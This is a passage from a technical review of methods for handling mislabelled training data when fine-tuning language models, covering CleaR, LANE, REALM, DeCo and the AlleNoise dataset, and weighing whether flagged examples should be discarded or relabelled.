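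Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and results from other models are less encouraging. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, LoRA did not protect GPT-2 from noise. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA lost more than 30 points on SST-2 at 40% symmetric noise. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,472 degrees of freedom, and an 8B model has dozens of large matrices, so capacity is probably not a constraint on datasets of ordinary size.

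One of Steele's results supports keeping all the examples. A detector called RACT trains one LoRA of rank 4 and one of rank 16, and flags the examples that only the larger one fits. On AG News with 30% symmetric noise, it found the wrong labels with an F1 score of 91.1%. Yet final accuracy with RACT was 91.46%, compared with 91.53% for ordinary training on the whole dataset. When the errors are random and the model isn't fitting them, even a good split between clean and mislabelled examples doesn't improve accuracy.

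### CleaR: fewer trainable modules for doubtful examples

CleaR, short for "clean routing", tries to save LoRA's limited capacity for the correct labels without removing any example. It works with any method that adds small trainable modules to the layers of a frozen model:

1. After a few warm-up epochs, CleaR fits a Gaussian mixture to the losses from the previous epoch, which gives each example a clean probability p.
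2. For every example and every layer, it decides at random whether to use that layer's module. The probability of using it is γp, where γ is a cap of at most 1 that the user sets, because some wrong labels have low losses.
3. In a layer where the module is off, the example passes through the frozen weights only and does not update the module.
4. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions close to the average of several earlier ones, since random routing would otherwise make training unstable.

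With 12 layers and a cap of 0.9, an example with a clean probability of 95% uses about ten modules on average. One with a clean probability of 5% uses about half a module, so in most passes it updates none. At test time CleaR treats every text as clean.

CleaR improved on LoRA's peak accuracy by 1.8 to 4.4 points across the four settings in the table, and was only slightly less accurate on clean data (53.3% against 53.6% on SST-5). Kim and colleagues also tested splitting directly by using the same Gaussian mixture for a hard split, training the modules only on the examples it classified as clean. On SST-5 with 60% symmetric noise, and with the extra loss term left out of both versions, the hard split reached 48.1% at its peak and 44.2% over the last epochs, while random routing by probability reached 49.9% and 48.6%. The model also memorised more of the wrong labels with the hard split,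 presumably because a wrong label that got past the cutoff then trained every module. This is good evidence for graded treatment, although it comes only from BERT on one dataset with one noise setting.

### LANE: weights from label-aware margins

An ordinary way to grade examples is to multiply each one's loss by a weight. Sosea and Caragea object to removal by Area Under the Margin because its threshold also discards hard examples. They also object that it treats all confusions alike, although a text about anger is less badly mislabelled as "fear" than as "joy". Their method, LANE, trains two BERT models together. The main one classifies, and the auxiliary one supplies a similarity weight w between 0 and 1. The label-aware margin is:

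LM = M / w if the ordinary margin M is negative, and LM = M otherwise

Sosea and Caragea illustrate this with two texts from an emotion dataset, both labelled "fear". The main model predicts "anger" for "The doctors do not have any options for him" and "trust" for a post thanking a website for its support. In both cases the logit for "fear" is 1.2 and the highest other logit is 1.8, so the margin is −0.6. Weighting by label similarity changes the first margin only to −0.67, because "fear" is close to "anger", but changes the second to −1.15, because "fear" is far from "trust". These figures imply similarity weights of about 0.9 and 0.5.

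The formula doesn't quite match this explanation. Sosea and Caragea compute w as the auxiliary model's probability, given the text, for the label that the main model predicts. If the auxiliary model also gives trust a probability near 1 for the thank-you post, w is close to 1 and the margin barely changes, even though both models now predict a different label from the one given. The weight measures closeness between labels only to the extent that the auxiliary model spreads its probability over labels it easily confuses.

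LANE then averages each example's label-aware margins over training so far. It takes all the examples whose average is negative and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those averages. An example with an average A below μ gets the weight

exp(−(A − μ)² / 2σ²)

and every other example keeps a weight of 1. If μ is −1.0 and σ is 0.5, an example at −0.67 keeps its full weight, one at −1.15 gets 0.96, and one at −2 gets 0.14. Many examples whose labels the model rejects therefore still count fully, on the assumption that they are hard but correct. LANE also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls texts with the same label together in the model's representation space and pushes others apart.

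Sosea and Caragea compared LANE with removal by Area Under the Margin on ten text datasets. LANE scored higher by an average of 2.88 points on the original datasets and 4.75 points when 40% of the labels were shuffled. They report these averages as F1, but they mix F1 scores with accuracies. At 20% noise, the average gain was only 2.0 points. On the original datasets, removal did slightly worse than plain BERT, so LANE beat plain BERT by about 2.6 points.

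The LANE results on noisy data may overstate the value of any protection against label noise, because the models in those experiments seem to have been unusually fragile. Shuffling 20% of the labels cut plain BERT's score on Empathetic Dialogues, which has 32 emotions, from 58.5 to 11.6, and at 40% plain BERT did not converge on any dataset. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% with 70% noise.

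The ablation experiments isolate the effect of weighting. The table gives the scores on four datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for the original data and the second is for data with 20% noise.

| Version | Empathetic Dialogues | SciHTC | Amazon reviews | RCV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by Area Under the Margin | 58.2 / 14.5 | 31.2 / 27.4 | 66.1 / 62.4 | 56.3 / 47.6 |
| LANE with ordinary margins | 58.7 / 14.7 | 32.4 / 28.5 | 66.8 / 61.2 | 57.3 / 45.2 |
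| LANE without weights | 59.1 / 13.8 | 32.1 / 29.3 | 68.2 / 61.3 | 57.9 / 46.2 |
| Full LANE | 60.8 / 15.9 | 34.1 / 30.5 | 69.7 / 63.1 | 59.3 / 49.4 |

The first two rows use the same kind of margin, one to remove examples and the other to weight them. Weighting was better by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the original data. With 20% noise, it was better on two datasets and worse on two, by as much as 2.4 points. Weighting was also combined with the contrastive loss, while removal was not. LANE's advantage therefore comes mostly from combining the rescaled margins with its other parts, and hardly at all from replacing removal with weights.

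### REALM: weights for annotators

Crowdsourced datasets often record who wrote each label, and *REALM* uses this to weight annotators instead of examples. It assumes that an annotator with expertise β gives the label that the model would predict with probability β, and otherwise picks one of the K classes at random:

P(observed label) = β × (model's probability for it) + (1 − β) / K

Fine-tuning learns β for each annotator along with the model's weights by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, which doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. An annotator whose labels fit what the model has learned from all the annotators ends up with a high β.

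Suppose the company with four departments has one annotator with β = 0.9 and another with β = 0.1, and the model gives an observed label a probability of 5%. Raising that to 95% lowers the loss from 2.66 to 0.13 if the first annotator wrote the label, but only from 1.47 to 1.14 if the second did, so the model has little reason to fit the second annotator's labels. Differentiating the loss shows that REALM in effect multiplies the ordinary cross-entropy update by

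β × (model's probability) / P(observed label)

which is the probability that the annotator wasn't guessing. At the starting point this weight is 0.64 for the first annotator and 0.02 for the second.

The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5 models of up to 780 million parameters on four datasets with real crowd labels. With one label per text, the 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% at recognising personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions when trained with REALM, and 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. REALM's average gain over the best applicable alternative was 2.9 points across the three datasets whose annotators differed in quality. The researchers had built these training sets from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which exaggerates the differences in quality that REALM exploits. REALM made no difference on the fourth dataset, GoEmotions, where trained raters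 of similar quality wrote the labels.

REALM needs a fixed set of labels, and it estimates expertise poorly when there are only two, because guessing is then right half the time. On one such task, it estimated an expertise (β) of only 0.28 for a simulated annotator who was right 90% of the time. It also gives each annotator a single number, so it can't represent someone who labels messages about shipping well but messages about double charges badly.

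### Masking single words

In named entity recognition, every word has its own label, so a practitioner can keep a sentence and ignore only a word whose label is doubtful. Merdjanovska and colleagues do this for machine-written labels in their 2026 study. They treat different kinds of error separately because the mix varies between datasets. Missed names made up about half to two-thirds of the errors on a set of biomedical texts, while the most common error on some versions of NoiseBench was a name with the wrong type.

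Their loss functions consider only words on which the small model currently disagrees with the label. They fit two overlapping curves, much like a Gaussian mixture, to the model's confidence on these words and set a threshold where a word is equally likely to belong to either curve. One version, the missing-name loss, applies this only to words that the dataset leaves unmarked and the model takes for names, and another, the entity loss, only to words that the dataset marks as names. The formula gives a word a weight of 1 if the model's confidence in its own prediction is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. Oddly, this keeps the labels that the model confidently rejects. The rule would make more sense if the score were the model's probability for the observed label.

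With DistilBERT, the best version for each of four datasets beat ordinary training by 0.8 to 2.0 points of F1, but these versions were chosen after seeing the test results. The missing-name loss, which Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend as the default, gained about 0.65 points on average and lost 0.2 on NoiseBench. Applying one threshold to all disagreements was worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets, by only 0.1 points on NoiseBench but by 5.2 on the biomedical texts. Most words are not names, and the model's confidence behaves differently on names, so a shared threshold masked many correct labels. Using separate thresholds for both groups at once also did worse than ordinary training, because it masked too much.

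### Weights and splits use the same scores

Merdjanovska and colleagues call their method reweighting, but every weight is 0 or 1, so it splits the data by word instead of by sentence. Any split can also be written as a weighted loss, with a weight of 1 for the clean subset and 0 for the flagged subset. Defenders of splitting can therefore reply that weighting is a refinement of their method, not an alternative to it.

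Weighting also does not automatically make the training signal cleaner. Suppose a detector sorts 300 messages into three groups of 100 and correctly assigns them clean probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%. A split at 50% keeps the first two groups, and 150 of their 200 labels are right, or 75%. Weighting every message by its clean probability gives a total weight of 180, of which 126 falls on correct labels, or 70%. However, weighting lets the model learn something from the 30 correct labels in the last group, which the split discards. This is worthwhile if those 30 are hard examples that teach the model something new, but harmful if they repeat what it already knows.

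Weights help most when the scores are unreliable near the cutoff, as they probably were in the CleaR comparison. With perfect scores, weights would hardly be needed. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the corrected version of NoiseBench to mask all the wrong labels and no others, the model scored nearly as well as one trained on clean data.

In practice, scores are computed from the same losses, margins and confidences that the splitting methods use, and they fail in the same cases. Once a model has learned a systematic mistake, such as labelling messages about double charges "refunds", the mislabelled messages have positive margins, and LANE gives each a weight of 1.

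## Do the methods find wrong labels or merely difficult examples?

Mislabelled examples have a high loss and a low margin, but so do correctly labelled examples that are hard for the model or come from a class it has rarely seen. A detector that confuses the two will discard or down-weight the examples that would have taught the model most.

Suppose that technical support accounts for only 1% of the company's messages, so that the model sees one about every three batches of 32. Partway through training, it might give four observed labels these probabilities:

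| Message | Observed label | Is the label right? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please send me my March invoice" | Shipping | No, a random slip | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| "Your app crashed while I was paying and now I see two charges" | Billing | Yes, but the text is hard | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| "The password email never arrives" | Technical support | Yes, but the class is rare | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| "You charged me twice for one order" | Refunds | No, a common human mistake | 0.40 | 0.92 |

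Flagging every example with a loss above 1 catches the random slip, but it also flags both correct labels and misses the mislabelled double charge. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would catch the double charge but still flag both correct labels. The double charge has a low loss because the model has partly learned the annotators' mistake as a rule.

The full training record contains more information than a single loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a mole mislabelled as melanoma with a correctly labelled mole that was hard for the model to classify. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the classes, could not reliably separate such cases. Tracking whether predictions matched the label over the whole run worked better. Predictions for mislabelled images mostly contradicted the label throughout, while those for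 hard, correctly labelled images sometimes matched it. A correctly labelled example would still look mislabelled on this measure if the model never learned its class.

Some texts have more than one defensible label, which makes the distinction harder to draw. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied this on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained every label they gave and then judged whether each explanation was valid. A label with no valid reason counts as an error, but if two different labels both have valid reasons, the difference counts as legitimate variation. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

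### Random errors and human errors

Real errors tend to be more plausible than simulated ones. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' news sentences, real errors include marking "Sunday" as a name and missing "Olympic", while simulated errors include marking "cycling" as a name and missing "Zurich".

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, built test data from disagreements between annotators. In one experiment, they used tweets in which every word has a part-of-speech label, replaced up to 20% of the labels with ones that dissenting annotators had given, and fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its true accuracy fell steadily as these human errors increased but stayed high when the errors were random. Random errors also had high, distinctive losses, whereas the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels.

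They also had crowd workers recheck reviews that Confident Learning had flagged in two sentiment datasets, with extra safeguards against careless or fraudulent answers.

| Flagged reviews | Majority confirmed the original label | No majority | Majority chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (1,310) | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Amazon reviews (1,000) | 49% | 15% | 36% |

About half or more of the reviews that a simple word-vector classifier flagged were false alarms, and people could not agree on many of the others. Chong and colleagues then flagged the same number of reviews by their loss under a fine-tuned DeBERTa that had not trained on them. The share with a wrong or disputed label rose from 41% to 68% for the film reviews and from 51% to 64% for the Amazon reviews. Among the 13 models they tried on the tweets, those that were better at the task were also better at finding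 errors. Some of the examples a detector flags as mislabelled are therefore just ones its model hasn't learned.

A detector can also raise few false alarms and still miss wrong labels that are easily confused with the right ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines models that have already memorised their wrong labels. For each example, the method records which weights the example's gradient would change, compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class, and flags the example if another label fits better. On three image collections, at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong on average. On a collection of 1,000 plant and animal species, the method caught 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one. On images labelled by people, it caught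 54% of the confusions between unrelated classes and 28% of those between related ones.

The method did much worse on text than on images. Li and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method's AUC averaged 0.95 over 22 image settings and 0.72 over nine text settings. That was still the best result on text among scores computed from the final model alone. The others, including the loss, got 0.53 to 0.58.

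### Area Under the Margin on text

Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, tested the Area Under the Margin with DistilBERT on SST-2 and on CoLA, a set of English sentences that experts marked as grammatically acceptable or not. They still assigned the planted examples to an imaginary class, but tried several thresholds because the one Pleiss and colleagues recommend gave worse results than no filtering.

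Some of the removed examples were plain errors, such as "a damn fine and a truly distinctive and a deeply pertinent film" with the label "negative". Others were fragments with no clear sentiment, such as "guts and". The filter also removed "as original and insightful as last week's episode of behind the music", which was labelled "negative". That line reads as sarcasm, so the label is probably right, but a model that treats "original and insightful" as praise will give it a low margin. Talukdar and colleagues say that many correct labels were removed this way, but give no count. They also found that the filtered examples overlapped considerably with the hard-to-learn region of a data map.

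On the original SST-2 data, filtering changed accuracy by between −0.15 and +0.11 points, less than the variation between runs. On CoLA, accuracy fell as filtering removed more examples. When SST-2 labels were flipped at random, the filter caught 60% to 65% of the flips. Filtering raised accuracy from 85.38% to 85.94% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 82.70% to 84.26% with 40% flipped.

The last figure allows a rough estimate of the damage. If the filter had caught 62% of the flips and removed no correct labels, about 20% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. Training on unfiltered data with 20% wrong labels gave 85.38%, about a point more than training on the filtered data. The gap is consistent with the filter having removed correct examples, though each figure comes from a single seed.

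Talukdar and colleagues think the problem arises because texts from opposite classes can be very similar. CoLA contains a dozen sentences about a boy playing the piano loudly. "The boy's loud playing of the piano drove everyone crazy" is acceptable and had an average margin of 0.99. One that begins "That piano, which the boy's playing loudly drove everyone crazy" is correctly labelled unacceptable and had a margin of −0.63. The model seems to rely on the shared words and give the whole group one label, so the correctly labelled exceptions look like errors. This explanation is based on reading the examples, not on a measurement.

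### Rare classes and DeCo

Small-loss selection usually applies one threshold to the whole dataset, which can remove a rare class from the clean subset. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2026) observed this in *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation* when they ran SelfMix on R8, a set of news reports in eight classes of very unequal size, with 40% asymmetric noise. Correct labels had lower losses than wrong ones in common classes but higher losses in rare classes, because the model had barely learned the rare classes. SelfMix gradually stopped choosing examples from one class and never chose correctly labelled examples from another.

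Their method, DeCo, selects class by class. From each class k it takes the examples with the lowest losses, up to this number:

min(R × N / K, N_k)

Here N is the number of examples, K the number of classes, N_k the size of class k, and R a rate that the user sets. With 10,000 messages, four departments and R = 0.5, the quota is 1,250 messages per department. If a department has only 100 messages, the method keeps all of them, including any with wrong labels, so it cannot find errors in very small classes.

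DeCo adds several output layers, called expert layers, to one BERT model. An example enters the clean subset only if it is within its class's quota and every expert layer is confident enough in the observed label, by the same test that NoiseAL applies to its small models. During training, DeCo randomly picks one layer as the classifier and uses the others to select examples. This keeps a layer from training on its own selections, but all the layers share an encoder and so probably make many of the same mistakes. As in NoiseAL, ChatGPT relabels most of the remaining examples, but DeCo's prompt also includes descriptions of the classes from Wikipedia.

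The table gives percentage accuracy on AG News at 40% noise. In the imbalanced version, the largest class is ten times the size of the smallest.

| Method | Asymmetric, balanced | Asymmetric, imbalanced | Instance-dependent, balanced | Instance-dependent, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.30 | 65.08 | 85.72 | 73.37 |
| Co-teaching | 89.38 | 84.01 | 88.72 | 82.89 |
| SelfMix | 87.80 | 86.56 | 87.45 | 77.78 |
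| DeCo | 93.27 | 90.84 | 92.75 | 90.33 |
| BERT, clean labels | 94.05 | 91.87 | 94.05 | 91.87 |

When classes are imbalanced, asymmetric noise can make the share of wrong labels in a class higher than the noise rate. Suppose the largest class has 1,000 texts, the next has 464, and 40% of the texts in each class are mislabelled as the next smaller class. The second class then gains 400 wrong labels and keeps 278 right ones, so 59% of its labels are wrong.

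On the imbalanced data, DeCo comes within about 1 to 1.5 points of the accuracy reached with clean labels, but its lead over Co-teaching is not all due to better selection, because DeCo also uses ChatGPT and Co-teaching does not. The ablations on TREC, which is naturally imbalanced, test DeCo's components separately. At 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy fell from 95.32% to 89.44% without the new selection rules, to 92.64% without the relabelled examples, and to 94.48% without the expert layers. However, NoiseAL, an earlier method by largely the same researchers that has no per-class quota, reached 95.80% here, so the quota may matter less than the ablation suggests, at least on TREC.

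### AlleNoise

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset with real labelling errors and known true labels. It contains 502,310 product titles from Allegro.com, a Polish online marketplace, machine-translated into English and sorted into 5,692 categories. The category is wrong for 74,094 of the products (15%). Allegro found these through customer complaints and staff clean-ups, and experts determined their true categories. The other products were chosen for their popularity, assuming that staff already check the listings that get the most traffic, so a few of their labels may still be wrong.

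A real error in AlleNoise puts a ceiling dome among the pendant lamps, whereas a random error might put an electric toothbrush among the winter tyres. To compare real errors with artificial ones, Rączkowska and colleagues made four artificial versions of the dataset, also with 15% wrong labels. The wrong category was a random one, the next one in the list, a sibling in the category tree (such as winter tyres for summer tyres), or one that a trained model tends to confuse with the right one. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, which reached 74.85% with correct labels.

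| Method | Random | Next in list | Sibling | Most confused | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.97 | 71.92 | 71.77 | 70.75 | 63.71 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 72.15 | 73.21 | 73.07 | 72.02 | 63.72 |
| Co-teaching | 72.42 | 71.99 | 71.55 | 70.57 | 63.32 |
| Self-paced learning | 72.56 | 68.29 | 67.57 | 65.58 | 59.10 |

The real errors lowered performance by 11.1 points, compared with 2.9 to 4.1 for the artificial ones. Early-learning regularisation, which discourages the model from abandoning its early predictions, helped with the three structured kinds of artificial error but not with the real ones. None of the nine methods that Rączkowska and colleagues tried gained more than 0.02 points on the real errors. Self-paced learning, the simplest form of small-loss selection, dropped the 15% of each batch with the highest losses in this study. It gained 0.6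 points on random errors but lost 4.6 on real ones. It started dropping examples at the first training step, before the losses were very informative, so a gentler version might have done less harm.

The models had learned the sellers' mistakes as rules. On held-out products that a seller had put in the wrong category, the models predicted the same wrong category up to 70% of the time. This almost never happened with random errors, and it happened 2% to 8% of the time with the sibling and most-confused errors.

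Many of the errors involve specialised categories. Sellers often list safety shoes under derby shoes or ankle boots, so correct "safety shoes" labels are rare and hard to learn, and they contradict the labels on most similar listings. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that the methods that drop examples did worst because they lose information about small categories that the model can't recover elsewhere.

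### Seven methods on three real datasets

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* compares seven methods on AlleNoise and on the Hausa and Yorùbá news datasets, whose errors come from labelling with word lists. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, and the figures are test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Hausa (50% noise) | Yorùbá (33%) | AlleNoise (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
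| Ordinary training | 49.80 | 67.02 | 65.75 |
| Co-teaching | 46.47 | 66.23 | 65.32 |
| SENT | 46.15 | 66.21 | 66.66 |
| LAFT | 50.56 | 69.13 | 66.57 |
| SelfMix | 50.81 | 69.27 | 67.67 |
| CleaR | 51.66 | 70.11 | 67.73 |
| NoiseAL | 52.34 | 72.13 | 69.80 |
| Delora | 60.12 | 78.56 | 76.28 |

Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. SENT, which trains a model to recognise wrong labels from features of another model's behaviour, did worse on two. Co-teaching lost 0.4 points on AlleNoise, the same as with XLM-RoBERTa in Rączkowska and colleagues' tests, so the loss doesn't seem to depend on the model. The two African test sets have only 582 and 379 articles, and Co-teaching's deficit of 0.8 points on Yorùbá amounts to three articles. SelfMix's gain of 1.9 points on AlleNoise is smaller than its standard deviation of 3.7.

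Delora's lead of 6 to 8 points over the next best method is large enough to hold despite these doubts. But the comparison measures only final accuracy, so it can't show whether Delora's two LoRAs separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. Delora and the second-placed method, NoiseAL, also both get labels from a large language model. Delora's prompt lists every possible label, which for AlleNoise would mean 5,692 category names for each of about 400,000 titles, or more than 20 billion tokens at ten tokens a name.

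### A rise in AUC from 0.52 to 0.92

In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained multilingual BERT to distinguish complex sentences from simple ones. They labelled every sentence from Wikipedia "complex" and every sentence from Vikidia, an online encyclopedia for children, "simple". Many of these labels are wrong because Wikipedia also contains simple sentences. The English data has about 341,000 sentences from Wikipedia and 22,000 from Vikidia, a ratio of 15 to 1. The French data is about six times as large, with a ratio of 6 to 1.

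Khallaf and Sharoff ran several noise-handling methods and retrained the model on the data each one kept. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random complex sentence higher than a random simple one, on test sentences they had cleaned by hand.

| Method | English: flagged | English: AUC | French: flagged | French: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.521 | – | 0.920 |
| Gaussian mixture on BERT vectors | 0.84% | 0.921 | 48.96% | 0.921 |
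| Small-loss selection | 6.75% | 0.830 | 19.18% | 0.918 |
| Co-teaching | 43.47% | 0.779 | 33.01% | 0.543 |
| Label smoothing | 20.00% | 0.812 | 25.02% | 0.940 |
| Sentences flagged by both Co-teaching and label smoothing | 0.13% | 0.924 | 8.10% | 0.924 |

The methods flagged between 0.84% and 43.47% of the same English sentences, so at most one of these rates can be close to the true noise rate. With the same settings, the Gaussian mixture flagged under 1% of the English data and nearly half of the French. It groups sentences by their vectors rather than their losses, so it tends to flag unusual text whether or not the label is wrong.

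Wrong labels are very unlikely to explain the English result. Removing the 476 of 363,000 sentences flagged by both Co-teaching and label smoothing raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.92. If wrong labels had done that much damage, the many simple Wikipedia sentences still labelled "complex" should have kept the AUC low. Khallaf and Sharoff note that a classifier that always predicts the more common class has an AUC of 0.5, close to the English baseline's score. The model trained on unfiltered French data scored 0.85 on English sentences, so multilingual BERT can learn the task. Most likely, the English baseline run failed to train and predicted "complex" for almost everything, and a small change to the data or the training was enough to avoid this. Co-teaching apparently failed in the same way on French, with an AUC of 0.54.

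It's also possible that a few badly corrupted sentences made the English training unstable. Repeating the baseline with other seeds, and again after deleting 476 random sentences, would show which explanation is right. The French baseline had no such problem, and the best method raised the French AUC only from 0.92 to 0.94.

Khallaf and Sharoff hand-checked a sample of sentences that three methods had all flagged. Of the 230 English sentences, 92 had nothing wrong with them and only 46 had a wrong label. Most of the rest were damaged text, such as broken sentences, leftover markup and lists, so the methods together found more damaged text than wrong labels. Damaged text may be worth deleting, but it is a different problem. Of the 237 French sentences, 78 were fine and 62 had a wrong label. Unlike Swayamdipta and colleagues with SNLI, Khallaf and Sharoff did not check unflagged sentences in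 the same way, so we can't tell whether wrong labels were more common among the flagged ones.

### What a convincing test needs

A test of whether a method finds wrong labels or merely difficult examples needs errors that people or labelling systems made, because random errors are too easy to find. It also needs verified true labels, so that researchers can count how many correct examples the method removes and from which classes. Finally, it needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random. Without this control, a gain may be due to a lucky training run, or a loss to having less data.

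The random control should remove the same number of examples from each class as the detector does. Otherwise, if the detector removes mostly one class, the comparison mixes the effect of changing the class balance with the effect of removing noise. A further run that removes only the verified errors would show how much there is to gain from removing mislabelled examples.

Li and colleagues came close to this on images. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across their settings, many of which used errors made by human annotators. Removing the same number at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points either way. On text, Shevchenko and Bruches compared flagged removal with random removal but had no verified labels. Rączkowska and colleagues did have verified labels, and their dataset, AlleNoise, contains everything needed to add the random comparison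 they left out.

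## Should flagged examples be discarded or relabelled?

Discarding the flagged examples throws away the correct labels among them. Relabelling keeps every text, but some of the new labels will be wrong, including some that replace correct ones. The better choice depends mostly on how accurate the flags and the new labels are, and whether there is data to spare.

### The trade-off in one example

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels. A detector flags 2,400 examples, of which 1,800 are mislabelled, so it misses 200 errors and flags 600 correctly labelled examples. The table compares four things a practitioner could do next. Flipping the flagged labels is an option only when there are two classes.

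| Treatment | Examples | Wrong labels | Noise rate | Rough worth in clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Discard the flagged examples | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% | 6,800 |
| Relabel them with 85% accuracy | 10,000 | 560 | 5.6% | 7,900 |
| Flip their labels | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 7,100 |

Relabelling leaves the 200 missed errors in place and adds 360 new ones. Flipping the flagged labels corrects all 1,800 errors among them but also makes 600 correct labels wrong.

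Discarding gives the lowest noise rate. Of the 7,600 unflagged examples, 7,400 have correct labels, so relabelling the 2,400 flagged examples would match that rate only if 97.4% of the new labels were correct. In general, relabelling matches discarding on noise only if its accuracy equals the selection precision (the share of unflagged examples with correct labels), so a better detector requires more accurate relabelling.

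Improving on the untouched dataset is much easier. A quarter of the flagged labels were already right, so any relabeller with an accuracy above 25% reduces the number of errors. Flipping the flagged labels reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong, because it changes the number of errors from qF to (1 − q)F, where F is the number of flagged labels and q is the share that are wrong.

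The noise rate doesn't account for how much data is left, so the table's last column does. With two classes and 20% random errors, 80 of every 100 labels are correct and 20 are wrong, which leaves a net signal of 60. In general, a noise rate of ρ multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ρ, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of that factor. So n noisy examples are about as useful as n(1 − 2ρ)² clean ones. By this measure, relabelling needs to be only about 72% accurate to match discarding, and even flipping the labels does slightly better than discarding.

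Most of the disagreement between the two camps comes from the gap between 97.4% and 72%. The 72% figure assumes that the relabeller's errors are random. If the relabeller instead labels every double charge as a refund, the model will learn that as a rule, and more data of the same kind won't help. The relevant accuracy is also the relabeller's accuracy on the flagged examples, which are usually harder than the rest.

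### What discarding costs

Shevchenko and Bruches's experiments on Russian text measure the loss in performance from discarding examples, because each filter has a control that removes the same number at random. The table shows their results for Dataset Cartography alongside those for Confident Learning, as the change in macro F1, in points, compared with training on all the data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Filter | Removed | Change, filtered | Change, random removal |
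|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 49,123 | Confident Learning | 3.8% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Emotions | 49,123 | Dataset Cartography | 9.3% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Acceptability | 8,524 | Confident Learning | 18.4% | −3.7 | −5.4 |
| Acceptability | 8,524 | Dataset Cartography | 14.5% | −2.0 | −3.4 |
| Entailment | 2,337 | Confident Learning | 35.5% | +1.3 | −12.1 |
| Entailment | 2,337 | Dataset Cartography | 11.0% | 0.0 | −5.9 |

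Filtering out flagged examples beat training on the full dataset in one of six cases, by 0.0134 F1 on the smallest dataset. It beat removing random examples in five of the six. The exception was Confident Learning on the emotion data, where random removal did better by 0.0005, although Shevchenko and Bruches write that both filtering methods beat random removal on every dataset.

The last column suggests that losing data hurts performance more in a small dataset than in a large one. Some of the drop on the entailment data must be due to chance, since losing 11% of a dataset shouldn't normally lower the score by six points, and each figure comes from one run on a small test set. Still, relabelling could have helped most on the smallest dataset, and the study didn't test it.

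Discarding looks much better on large image collections. Li and colleagues removed flagged images in 11 settings and retrained. Their method, which uses the gradients of a model that has already memorised the wrong labels, gave an average test accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 90.3% for Confident Learning and 85.8% for removing the images with the highest loss. Confident Learning removed up to 2.8 times as many images as the gradient method, and about 15% of the images it removed had correct labels, compared with 6% for the gradient method. Losing these extra images made no visible difference to accuracy, which fits Brodley and Friedl's advice that wrong labels do more harm than lost examples when data is plentiful.

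Li and colleagues' method also proposes a new label for each image it flags. Across 19 settings, the label it proposed for a mislabelled image was correct between 39% and 93% of the time, with a median of 73%. Li and colleagues retrained only after removing the flagged images, so it's unclear how training on the proposed labels would have affected accuracy.

### Test labels with the same mistakes

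Experiments like the Russian one may underestimate the benefit of cleaning, because their test labels come from the same source as their training labels. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) is an extreme case from outside language modelling. It uses 870,514 apps, each labelled "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a later date. The label is supposed to indicate a policy violation, but some developers withdraw their own apps and some spam stays in the store.

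Removing the apps flagged by any of three detectors never improved the model, and performance fell further as more apps were removed. Yet the labels flagged by all three detectors did contradict the rest. A model trained only on those 3,021 training apps reached an AUC of 0.25, meaning it usually ranked the test apps in the wrong order. The test labels record market status, as the training labels do, so a model that learned the actual policy better could still score worse on them.

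Nahum and colleagues measured this effect on text. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on uncorrected labels and scored it on the same 640 test examples before and after experts corrected the test labels. Its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while the AUC of GPT-4, which had not been fine-tuned on the data, rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Of the test examples whose labels changed, 58% were corrected to "consistent", but DeBERTa predicted "consistent" for only 36%. It had learned the annotators' habit of marking too many texts as inconsistent, which raised its score on the uncorrected test labels.

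### Filtering or flipping with DeBERTa

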